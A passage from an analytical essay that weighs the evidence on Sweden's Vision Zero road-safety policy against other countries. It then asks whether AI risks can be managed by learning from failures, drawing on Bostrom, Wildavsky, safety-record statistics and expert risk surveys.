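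### What full compliance would achieve

The same analysts estimated what would happen if Sweden carried out every known measure by 2050. In that scenario, all busy roads with limits of 80 km/h or more would have a median barrier, every new car would meet the highest safety rating, and everyone would obey the speed limit, drive sober and wear a belt or helmet. Sweden would still have about 35 road deaths a year, almost 85% fewer than in the late 2010s. To make road travel as safe as train travel, it would have to cut deaths to about five a year.

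Much of the gain depends on drivers obeying speed limits. With existing plans alone, the analysts expected 103 deaths in 2050. Full compliance with speed limits would reduce this to 73, and better infrastructure and the remaining measures would reduce it further to 35. Cars that prevent speeding could bring about full compliance, but until drivers have them, road engineers cannot control this part of the gain.

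Elvik (2023), in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, made a similar estimate for Norway. He defined full compliance for speed limits, road design, road maintenance, vehicle safety and obedience to traffic law, and calculated that it would cut deaths by 50–70%, which he considers conservative. He also notes that many countries, including Norway, do not follow the principles they have endorsed. Sweden does not fully comply either, as its speeding figures show. Evaluations of national Vision Zero policies therefore measure the effects of partial compliance.

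### Why engineers could design in advance

Road engineers knew the physical cause of crash injuries and could measure it. In 1970 the American researcher William Haddon described injuries as the result of energy reaching the body, and by the time Tingvall and Haworth wrote, the link between speed and safety was one of the best-known relationships in the field. The exact limits were uncertain, but there was good reason to believe that lower speeds would save lives. AI developers have no comparable quantity to measure and keep below a known limit.

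Researchers could also correct the limits later, because investigators kept recording the speeds of new crashes. The German study of pedestrian injuries also covered 7,383 car drivers, 2,477 cyclists and 424 motorcyclists.

Even on the roads, the method works less well when harm depends on many factors. The Road Safety Foundation found too little evidence to recommend a safe speed for crashes where a car runs off the road, because the outcome depends on what the car hits, the angle of impact and the distance from the lane. It instead recommends protecting the roadside for the speeds people already drive.

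## Whether Vision Zero reduced deaths more than other policies

Sweden had fewer road deaths in 2025 than in any other year since the Second World War. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, gives 203 deaths, compared with 541 in 1997, when parliament adopted Vision Zero. That is a fall of 62%, but deaths were already falling before 1997, and they also fell in countries with other policies. To credit Vision Zero with the improvement, researchers have to estimate how many road deaths Sweden would have had without it.

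### Swedish deaths before and after 1997

Swedish statisticians have changed what they count as a road death. *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (Trafikanalys, 2015) reports that the official figures for 1994–2002 included people who died of illness in traffic, 34 of them in 1997. The figures for 1994–2009 also included suicides. Officials identified between 17 and 36 suicides a year in 2010–2014. If 1997 had a similar number, the comparable count for that year is about 470–490, and deaths fell by 57–59% between then and 2025.

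Some sources give a provisional figure of 192 deaths for 2021, which is lower than the 2025 figure. It cannot be final, because Trafikanalys ranks the 204 deaths of 2020 as the second-lowest total.

Deaths fell much faster in some periods than in others. The figures below exclude deaths from illness. The first four rows include suicides wherever Trafikanalys lists them, and the last row excludes them.

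| Period | Deaths at start and end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1989 | 1,307 to 904 | −1.9% |
| 1989–1997 | 904 to 507 | −7.0% |
| 1997–2003 | 507 to 529 | +0.7% |
| 2003–2010 | 529 to 283 | −8.5% |
| 2010–2025 | 266 to 203 | −1.8% |

Deaths fell steeply in the eight years before Vision Zero and rose slightly in the six years after it. The rise is weak evidence against the policy, since Sweden opened its first 2+1 road only in 1998 and needed years to build many more. Deaths then almost halved in seven years, before the decline slowed again. Parliament's goal stayed the same throughout, so it alone cannot explain these changes of pace.

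One way to estimate how many road deaths Sweden would have had without Vision Zero is to extend the earlier trend. Deaths fell by an average of 3.4% a year from 1970 to 1997. At that rate, Sweden would have had about 190 in 2025, slightly fewer than it did. But the estimate depends heavily on which years are used. Extending the 1970–1989 trend gives 294 deaths, which would make Vision Zero look very successful, while extending the 1989–1997 trend gives 67, which would make it look like a serious failure. There is no good reason to prefer one of these trends, and the steepest could hardly have lasted another 28 years.

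Between 2000 and 2020, deaths on Sweden's rural roads fell from 404 to 121, or 70%, and deaths of car occupants fell by 73%, according to the International Transport Forum's profile of Sweden, *Road Safety Report 2021* (2022). Engineers put most of the new barriers on rural roads, so this is roughly what one would expect if the barriers worked. However, safer cars would also have protected car occupants, and deaths on urban roads fell almost as much, by 63%. Motorcyclists' deaths fell by only 23%.

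### Targets that Sweden met and missed

The Swedish government set interim targets on the way to zero, and other targets came from the European Union.

| Target | Maximum deaths | Actual deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2007 | 270 | 471 | Missed |
| Sweden, 2020 | 220 | 204 | Met |
| EU-level target, 2020 | 133 | 204 | Missed |
| Sweden, 2030 | 133 | 203 in 2025 | Open |
| EU-level target, 2030 | 110 | 203 in 2025 | Open |

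Sweden's first target was to halve road deaths between 1996 and 2007, but they fell by only 12%.

Sweden met its 2020 target of 220 road deaths, with some help from the pandemic and a change in the definition of a road death. The pandemic reduced traffic by 7% that year, although the ITF reports an assessment that this did not have a dramatic effect on deaths. Sweden had recorded 221 deaths in 2019, before the pandemic. The change in definition may have mattered more. The target was about half the 2006–2008 average, which included suicides, but the 2020 count excluded them. Adding even 17 suicides, the lowest number recorded in 2010–2014, would bring the 2020 total to 221, so Sweden probably missed the target narrowly under the old definition.

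The EU-level target for 2020 was much harder because it required Sweden to halve its road deaths from their unusually low 2010 level. Deaths rose to 319 in 2011, as expected from regression to the mean.

To meet its own target for 2030, Sweden would have to reduce road deaths by about 8% a year from 2025. It did so between 2003 and 2010, but its average reduction since then has been below 2% a year. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025), a summary by the Swedish Transport Administration, gives a stricter EU-level limit of 110 deaths. In a preliminary assessment reported in The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025*, the European Commission listed five countries as on track to halve road deaths by 2030, including Denmark but not Sweden.

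### How other countries did

Sweden is among the safest countries in the world for road users. Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe's sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026) gives the European Commission's final figures, released in October 2026. Sweden and Norway each had 19 road deaths per million people, compared with 24 in Denmark, 34 in the Netherlands and 43 across the EU.

Sweden already had some of the safest roads in Europe before it adopted Vision Zero. In 1997 it had 61 deaths per million people, the second-lowest rate among the countries now in the EU, after Malta. The United Kingdom had 64, the Netherlands 75 and Denmark 93. Researchers who compared Sweden, Britain and the Netherlands in detail found that Britain had the lowest death rate for the distance driven in 2000, with 7.28 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, compared with 8.44 in Sweden and 8.48 in the Netherlands.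 It did so without Vision Zero and with less motorway per person than the other two, a disadvantage because motorways were almost five times as safe as other roads.

Despite Britain's overall lead, its pedestrians and motorcyclists faced the highest risk in the three countries, while its car occupants faced the lowest. Swedish car occupants faced the highest risk, so Sweden had more to gain from barriers and safer cars. Since Sweden had barely begun to rebuild its roads by 2000, the comparison mainly shows where the countries started.

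A fairer test is how far deaths fell after 1997. The last column shows how many deaths Sweden would have had in 2025 if its official count had fallen by the same percentage as deaths in each of the other places.

| | Deaths in 1997 | Deaths in 2025 | Fall | Swedish deaths at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 541 | 203 | 62% | 203 |
| Denmark | 489 | 143 | 71% | 158 |
| Britain | 3,743 | 1,538 | 59% | 222 |
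| Netherlands | about 1,250 | 759 | 39% | about 330 |
| United States | 42,013 | 36,640 | 13% | 472 |
| The 27 countries now in the EU | 57,238 | 19,350 | 66% | 183 |

Comparing Sweden with the United States could suggest that Vision Zero prevented 269 deaths in 2025, while comparing it with Denmark could suggest that it caused 45 more. The change in definition also makes the fall in Sweden's official figures look larger, and without it the fall would be about the same as Britain's. Population growth makes the fall look smaller. Sweden's death rate per million people fell by 69%, about the same as the 68% fall in the 27 EU countries but less than the falls in Norway (72%) and Denmark (74%).

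The British figure for 1997 includes Northern Ireland, but the 2025 figure, from the transport research company TRL (2026), does not. This exaggerates the fall by one or two percentage points. The American figure for 2025 is an early estimate.

The Dutch figures are the hardest to compare because there are two counts of road deaths. The 1997 count available for comparison with other countries is 1,163, but national statisticians use a fuller count. In 2000 the fuller count was 1,166 and the other was 1,082. Raising the 1997 figure in the same proportion gives about 1,250. The gap between the two counts has since grown. Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025* gives 759 deaths, or about 42 per million people, while the Commission's rate of 34 per million implies little more than 600. On the national count, the Netherlands is no longer much safer than the EU average.

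The countries' results look most alike between 1997 and 2010, although their policies differed. Road deaths fell by 49% in both Britain and the Netherlands, by 48% in Denmark and in the 27 EU countries together, and by 44% in Sweden, counted on a constant definition.

Between 2010 and 2025, road deaths fell by another 44% in Denmark and 35% in the EU, but by only 24% in Sweden and about 19% in Britain. In the Netherlands, they rose by 19%. Sweden had unusually few deaths in 2010, and measuring from its 2010–2012 average raises its fall to 30%.

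### What policy each country followed

The other countries all did more than repair the places where crashes had happened, so the table does not compare an anticipatory regime with a purely reactive one.

Denmark worked towards numerical targets under the motto that every accident is one too many, which is similar in spirit to Vision Zero. *Trafikulykker for året 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Danish Road Directorate (Vejdirektoratet), lists a lower alcohol limit, penalty points on driving licences and speed cameras across the country in its timeline of measures. Denmark also raised the speed limit on some motorways from 110 to 130 km/h, the opposite of what the Safe System method usually recommends, and still reduced deaths by more than Sweden did.

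Britain set numerical targets for 2000 and 2010 and then had no national target for more than a decade. UKROEd's *DfT data highlights role for driver education under new strategy* describes the strategy that ended this gap in January 2026 with a target of reducing the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035. Britain's progress in reducing deaths slowed considerably in the years without a target. This fits the idea that targets help, but progress also slowed in Sweden, which had one.

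The Netherlands followed Sustainable Safety, which shares most of Vision Zero's engineering. The United States relied on federal vehicle standards and traffic laws that vary by state. Some of its cities adopted Vision Zero from 2014, and in 2022 the federal transport department endorsed the Safe System approach.

France acted mainly on drivers. In 2003 it began to install automatic speed cameras as part of a campaign to enforce traffic law. Deaths fell by 28% in two years, from 7,655 in 2002 to 5,530 in 2004, while in Sweden they fell by about 10%. France started from a much worse position, but its example suggests that a country can make a large and rapid improvement without relying mainly on redesigned roads.

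### Why these comparisons do not show cause

European countries bought many of the same cars, so crash protection improved and electronic stability control became common whether or not a government had adopted Vision Zero. Medical care also improved, and the recession that began in 2008 reduced driving in many countries. These shared causes probably explain a large part of the similar falls in deaths before 2010. Sweden may also have influenced other countries' policies and car design, in which case comparing Sweden with them would understate what Vision Zero achieved.

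Countries that start with high death rates have more easy improvements left to make. Between 1997 and 2025, Spain's rate fell from 142 to 36 deaths per million people, and Estonia's from 199 to 31. Both falls were steeper than Sweden's, but each country was partly catching up with measures that Sweden already had. Sweden's 62% fall is therefore more impressive than it looks in the table. This affects the comparison with Britain less, because Britain and Sweden had nearly the same rate in 1997.

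Changes in who travels, and how, can hide the effects of a policy. Cyclists accounted for 281 of the 759 Dutch road deaths in 2025, and at least 41% of those cyclists were riding electric bicycles. The rise in cyclists' deaths since 2024 was entirely among men aged 70 and over. Statistics Netherlands found that deaths among older cyclists had not risen relative to their numbers over 25 years, so part of the long-term increase comes from an ageing population. More than a third of the cyclists aged 70 and over who died had not collided with anyone or anything, and measures that keep cars from hitting people do little to prevent such deaths.

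That explanation accounts for only part of the rise in Dutch road deaths. Between 2014 and 2025, annual deaths rose by 96 among cyclists, but also by 41 among car occupants and by 52 among everyone else. The Dutch government has told parliament that it wants to stop casualties from rising and is preparing a national goal for 2035 as a step towards zero in 2050. Deaths have therefore risen over about a decade in the country that adopted the approach first, with much of its safer road design already in place.

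Counts of deaths also leave out serious injuries, which Vision Zero aims to eliminate along with deaths. In Denmark, deaths fell by 20% between 2015 and 2025, but serious injuries fell by only 3%. In Britain in 2025, deaths fell by 4% while the number of people killed or seriously injured rose from 29,467 to 29,918, according to Highways Magazine. Injury figures are less reliable than death figures because police miss many injuries, but a government could come close to its goal on deaths and remain far from its goal on injuries.

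### Evaluations that estimated a counterfactual

The most favourable national estimate comes from the Netherlands. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, assessed the first ten years of Sustainable Safety by comparing deaths in 2007 with an estimate of how many there would have been without the measures taken. It found about 30% fewer deaths. The national count for 2007 was 791, so the estimate implies that there would otherwise have been about 1,130:

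791 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 1,130

The measures would then have prevented about 340 deaths that year. The benefits were 3.6 times the costs, so a government could have justified building the same roads by the cost-benefit test that Vision Zero's founders rejected, without accepting their ethical rule.

The estimate assumes that Dutch deaths would have fallen only slightly without the programme, since the fuller count was already down to 1,166 in 2000. As a rough check against other countries, deaths fell by about 37% in the Netherlands between 1997 and 2007, but by only 18% in Britain, 17% in Denmark and 13% in Sweden. If Dutch deaths had followed the average of those three, there would have been about 1,050 in 2007. The actual number was about a quarter lower, which is reasonably close to SWOV's figure. However, deaths fell by 42% in Germany and 45% in France over the same ten years, so a comparison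 with those two countries would show no Dutch advantage.

Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, studied Norway, which adopted Vision Zero in 2001. They defined measurable key elements of the Safe System approach and tested whether changes in those elements went together with changes in the number of people killed or seriously injured, rather than simply comparing the years before and after adoption. They used negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce.

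This is a better design than a before-and-after comparison because it measures what Norway did rather than what its parliament declared. If the approach works, casualties should fall more when the authorities carry out more of it. Elvik and Nævestad found patterns broadly consistent with this prediction. They concluded it was "highly likely" that the approach had contributed to a larger improvement than Norway would otherwise have had.

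They also wrote that their models do not support a causal interpretation. Such an interpretation would become plausible only if the same patterns appeared in other data, and even then it could be contested. Many things in Norway changed in the same direction over the same years. If roads, cars and hospitals all improved steadily while casualties fell, a model of one country cannot reliably separate their effects. Their "highly likely" therefore relies partly on other knowledge, such as the evidence that lower speeds and median barriers prevent deaths. That is reasonable, but the Norwegian data add only modestly to the case. Elvik's support carries some weight because he was one of Vision Zero's sharpest critics in 1999.

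Many countries set numerical targets without adopting Vision Zero. Other researchers found that countries with such targets had 7% fewer deaths. A target gives officials a deadline and makes failure visible, so an effect of this size is believable. But governments that set targets may already care more about road safety, and some may set them after a run of bad years, when deaths are likely to fall anyway.

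A 7% effect would also be almost impossible to detect in one country's record. It would have amounted to 38 deaths in Sweden in 1997, and chance can raise or lower the annual total by more than 40. The finding concerns targets that a government expects to reach, so it supports Sweden's interim targets more directly than the final goal of zero.

### American cities that adopted the name

Some American cities adopted the goal before they had rebuilt their streets. San Francisco committed to Vision Zero in 2014 and aimed to end traffic deaths within ten years. It missed that deadline, and in 2026 the city reported more severe crashes than in 2014. This does not show that the commitment made things worse. Road deaths across the United States rose from about 32,700 in 2014 to more than 43,000 in 2021, so a city with no policy of its own would probably have done badly too.

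New York City also began Vision Zero in 2014. *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026), the new mayor's action plan, credits street redesigns, automated enforcement, stronger laws and public engagement with saving hundreds of lives and bringing deaths to historic lows. However, the city is evaluating its own programme, and the plan's summary does not set out what would have happened without the programme. The city also calls the new plan a "reset", which seems inconsistent with its claim of success.

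The same plan contains good evidence that construction lagged behind the goal. The mayor writes that his administration restarted "long-stalled" redesigns on several major streets, including McGuinness Boulevard in Brooklyn and Fordham Road in the Bronx. New York had therefore been committed to zero deaths for years while it left these projects unfinished. The city is now lowering the speed limit to 15 mph (24 km/h) at up to 2,300 school locations, a measure that closely follows the Safe System method.

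New York's priorities still differ from Sweden's. The first of the plan's eight goals is to remove dangerous drivers from the streets, and the fifth is to expand safer street design. The city's reason is that nearly half of its traffic deaths involve a driver with no valid licence, a previous suspension or several convictions. A Swedish designer would accept that figure but try to build streets where such drivers could not kill anyone.

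Hoboken, a city of about 60,000 people across the river from New York, had no traffic deaths in the seven years after January 2017. Among other changes, it removed parking spaces next to junctions so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other. The deaths stopped about two years before the city formally adopted Vision Zero in 2019, so adopting the policy cannot have initially stopped them.

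A small city can also reach zero by luck. A city of Hoboken's size would average 1.1 deaths a year at Sweden's national rate of 1.9 per 100,000 people, and would have none in about one year out of three. The chance of seven years in a row without a death would be about one in 3,000. But only a quarter of Swedish deaths happen in built-up areas, which are a fairer comparison for a dense city. On that basis Hoboken would average about 0.3 deaths a year, and the chance of seven years without a death would be roughly one in seven. Hoboken's streets were probably about as safe as those of a Swedish town, which is remarkable for an American city.

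### The recent fall in American deaths

Any American city that reports progress in 2025 or 2026 has to allow for a national fall in traffic deaths. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) reports 41,025 deaths in 2023, 39,254 in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025. The 2025 fall was nearly 7%, so a city whose deaths fell by 7% that year only matched the national trend.

The decline continued in the first half of 2026, when an estimated 16,750 people died, down from 17,175 a year earlier. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that Americans drove 0.8% more over the same period, and that the death rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02 per 100 million miles. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) calls this the lowest rate since 2014 and a retreat from a pandemic spike. Part of the improvement may therefore be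 a return to normal.

The American rate is about 6.3 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. Sweden's was 2.6 in 2020, and it last matched the current American rate some time between 2000 and 2010. The US federal government endorsed the Safe System approach in 2022, shortly before deaths began to fall, but this is poor evidence that the endorsement helped, because few roads can have changed that quickly and deaths were likely to fall after the pandemic anyway.

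### How strong the case for Vision Zero is

Sweden's road death rate is among the lowest in the world, but it already was before 1997. The claim that Sweden has made more progress than other countries since then is weak. It has improved much more than the United States and the Netherlands, about as much as Britain, and less than Denmark. A fair adjustment for Sweden's low starting point would make its progress look better, but nobody can say by how much.

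The evidence is much stronger for the designs than for the goal. Studies of barriers and lower speeds support the Safe System method more strongly than any national total does. The Dutch and Norwegian evaluations also support the designs more than the goal, because both concern measures that the authorities carried out. Sweden's record fits this view too. The government relaunched Vision Zero in 2016 because casualties had stagnated since 2010. At that point, almost twenty years after Sweden adopted the goal, drivers on its state roads were no better at keeping to the speed limit than in 1996.

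Building work can be slow even when officials know what is needed. From 2016, the Swedish Transport Administration planned to lower the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on about 2,200 km of road and to install median barriers on just over 400 km more. By the time the ITF compiled its report, the agency had lowered the limit on about 450 km and put barriers on 270 km.

The goal may still have mattered by persuading officials to build barriers they would otherwise have rejected. The rapid spread of the 2+1 road makes this plausible, as does Tingvall's account of the planners he worked with. But Denmark and Britain made comparable progress without formally committing to zero, and San Francisco committed to zero but did not make comparable progress. To measure the goal's effect, researchers would have to compare how much safety work similar countries did with and without the goal, and none of these evaluations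 did that.

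## When a society can learn from failures and when it cannot

Researchers can argue over what Vision Zero achieved because they have thousands of deaths to compare, from many countries and many years. Road engineers overestimated their own work for decades, but the crash records eventually let them correct the mistake. A government can rely on reacting to harm when four conditions hold:

- Failures are frequent, so investigators can compare them.
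- Each failure is bounded, so society can change course afterwards.
- Investigators can find the causes.
- Fixes arrive faster than exposure to the hazard grows.

### Roads and AI under the four conditions

Road crashes easily meet the first two conditions. Even Sweden has about 200 road deaths a year to study, and a typical fatal crash kills one or two people. The causes of injury are usually clear too. But between about 1945 and 1970, car use grew faster than authorities could make roads and cars safer, and deaths rose in most highly motorised countries.

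*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes a similar experience with pesticides in the United States. Soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying, and by the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Persuasive evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful took much longer to accumulate, about 25 years. Morone and Woodhouse still conclude that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier. They doubt that trial and error can work as well for all of the more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use, which are too many to watch one by one. They also doubt that it can work as well where one trial exposes the whole planet or does irreversible damage.

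Everyday AI errors are frequent enough to learn from. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. A flaw that harmed one in a million of them each week would harm about 700 people, so a pattern would soon appear if somebody was recording the cases. Most such errors also do limited harm. Weaknesses in a sepsis-prediction program made by the American company Epic, for example, came to light when hospitals used it.

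The causes of failures are harder to find in AI than on the roads. A crash investigator can measure a skid mark or a crushed door, but AI developers often cannot tell what in a model's training produced a harmful answer. They may therefore block the known examples and leave the cause in place.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user within days, whereas a new safety device takes many years to reach most cars. But a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies. Exposure to AI is also growing much faster than traffic ever did. In the year to February 2026, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour, measured by the time a human programmer would need, and agents can now do much longer ones. Pendleton,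 Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI use in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to safeguard it.

Reacting can work for most recurring AI harms if developers find the causes and fix them quickly. After an irrecoverable failure, it is by definition too late for a fix to help, however skillfully developers investigate the cause.

### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

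The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about the gravest risks in general in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person and how probable they are. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom argues that people learned to manage dangers such as epidemics, earthquakes, wars and car accidents by living through them repeatedly. Humanity survived these events and adjusted its habits and institutions. It could not do so after an existential disaster, so he calls the reactive approach "unworkable" for such risks. People would have to foresee the threat and pay for preventive action before the first case.

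He also gives reasons to expect too little prevention. People find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster they have never seen. Because prevention would benefit everyone, each country is also tempted to leave it to others.

Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people can act only on the probabilities they have. The physicists could at least calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, but nobody has equations for working out whether AI will cause a disaster.

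Bostrom argues that waiting for the first disaster is a bad policy if it would leave nobody able to learn from it. This argument is sound, but it does not show that a particular technology carries such a risk, or which precautions would reduce it.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies were already too inclined to prevent harm in advance. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority restricts what people may try, with resilience, in which people try things, make mistakes and learn to recover. He called the extreme form of anticipation "trial without error", because nobody may try anything until they can guarantee it will do no harm. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews the argument in detail.

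Wildavsky argued that safety and danger usually come from the same things. In Phillips's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he gives the example of chlorine in drinking water, which produces chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but also prevents worse diseases. A rule against adding any carcinogen to water would make people less safe. Since nobody can know the best mixture of benefits and harms in advance, people have to find it through use.

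Wildavsky also argued that regulators who try to prevent every predicted harm will spend heavily on harms that would never have happened. That money could have made people richer, and richer people are generally healthier. Wealth and knowledge also help against dangers that nobody predicted. He gave the example of AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy for it, but a strong biotechnology industry helped people respond.

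Wildavsky kept to this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days later, he argued that accidents show that risk is part of life. Morone and Woodhouse report that people living within fifty miles of the plant received an average dose of less than 1% of their yearly background radiation. The accident exposed faults in design, maintenance and management with very little harm to health. Wildavsky thought a society should be willing to learn from errors of this kind.

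Road safety gives Wildavsky some support. Regulators learned that drivers would revolt against the seat-belt interlock, and that early airbags could kill small children, only after these devices were in use. But much of the learning he praised depended on governments. Short points out that scientists discovered many hazards by monitoring public health, and that governments might not have organised this monitoring if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. Short also objects that the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who gain from the trial.

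The claim that wealth brings safety is weaker for rich countries than for poor ones. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, agrees that the claim holds on average but notes that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. A precaution that slightly slows growth in a rich country may therefore cause few deaths, or none.

### What Wildavsky conceded about catastrophe

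Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people could predict a change and knew what to do about it, and otherwise wanted more resilience and less anticipation. In the interview, he said that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that does no more harm than the danger itself.

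That concession depends on how much people know and has little to do with how bad the harm would be. Wildavsky and Weiner came closer to Bostrom in an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978). They imagined a situation in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, so people would need "to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". But Wildavsky and Weiner were describing how the world might look to a society that had lost confidence in itself, so the concession is limited.

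The hardest case for him is a possible catastrophe that nobody understands well. Its severity is a reason to act early, but early action may not work when people know so little about the danger. When he discussed releasing genetically engineered organisms, he favored going ahead because the benefits were large and even the critics thought disaster unlikely.

His own theory suggests a limit to resilience. Under what he called the rule of sacrifice, a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. For example, when a bad restaurant closes, people eat elsewhere. The system stays stable only if the failure doesn't spread beyond the part where it began. Short adds that backups are useful only when they fail independently of what they back up. Companies that build their products on the same frontier model do not meet that condition.

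### What a clean safety record can prove

Developers and users may take comfort from the fact that an AI system has not yet caused a disaster. Statistics gives a way to work out how much comfort this should be. Suppose each deployment of a system has the same probability p of failing, and that the deployments are independent. The probability that n deployments all go safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

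(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 safe deployments, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 failures in a million deployments. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million safe deployments.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 1,000 safe deployments are too few to distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 deployments.

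An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users can collect three million uses very quickly, but those uses may not be independent. If a failure depends on how the developer trained the model, a million conversations with that model may be closer to one trial than to a million. Thirty models without a disaster would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of disaster per model. Even that bound assumes that the next model resembles the previous thirty, and it will probably be more capable.

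A clean record is even less informative about the very worst failures. If a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the count of such failures would be zero whenever anyone checked. Morone and Woodhouse tried to explain why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They found that deliberate precautions had probably helped, but they had to study the precautions themselves, because the absence of catastrophes was equally consistent with luck.

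### When a precaution pays for itself

A regulator who cannot rule out a disaster still has to decide how much to spend on avoiding it. A precaution is worth taking if:

cost < probability × loss × effectiveness

Effectiveness is the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Economists apply the same reasoning to crash barriers. For roads, however, engineers can estimate the probability and the effectiveness from thousands of past crashes.

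Consider a hypothetical precaution that costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The answer depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is:

| Probability of disaster per year | Expected benefit per year | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $5 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $1 billion | $1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | $0.05 |

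The precaution breaks even if the annual probability of disaster is 1 in 5,000. By the 3/n rule, establishing that the probability is below that level would take about 15,000 years without a disaster, with the danger unchanged throughout, so nobody will ever measure it this way. Someone who thinks the probability is 1 in 100 will disagree about the precaution with someone who thinks it is 1 in 100,000, even if they agree about everything else.

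Making the loss larger does not solve the problem. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that a vast number of people could live in the future. On one of his more cautious estimates, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. With a loss that large, almost every precaution passes the test, including precautions that conflict, so the rule gives little help in choosing between them. For example, banning advanced AI might prevent extinction by AI, but it might also delay a medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

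The break-even calculation is more useful for cheap precautions. An equally effective safety test that cost $10 million would break even at a probability of 1 in 500,000. People who disagree widely about the danger could still agree to pay for it.

### What the experts' estimates add

When there is no record of failures, researchers can ask experts to estimate the risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 AI experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks might do over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise.

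"Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations added no new precautions specific to AI. With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. For dangerous capabilities, which include the ability to deceive people or develop weapons, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12%.

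Putting those figures into the break-even rule shows how rough they are. Precautions that cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by about ten percentage points would be worth up to $10 billion. If the catastrophe were instead a million deaths, each valued at the $6.1 million that the American vehicle safety agency used for its rear-camera rule, the same precautions would be worth up to $610 billion. Both losses are the smallest of their kind that count as catastrophic, yet the second is about sixty times the first. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

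The estimates may also be too high. Some participants volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse disaster, one that kills 800 million people. The study did not cover which precautions would work or what they would cost, and the experts may have had different ones in mind.

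A million deaths is also fewer than road crashes cause worldwide in a year. Society could recover from many of the events the experts had in mind. Their answers therefore support preparing for large accidents more than they support believing that an irrecoverable failure is likely.

Someone who wants governments to regulate AI before an irrecoverable failure has to defend four claims: that AI could cause such a failure, that it could happen without smaller failures first, that people can design useful safeguards without having seen it, and that the safeguards are worth their cost.

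### Could an AI failure be irrecoverable?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He also described an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of the people it infects. AI has since made the virus a more practical concern. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those results are weak evidence that the models would do so, but they leave the possibility open.

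Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to doubt the more sudden scenarios. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI system finds it. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). If these limits hold, people should usually have time to notice a problem and correct it.

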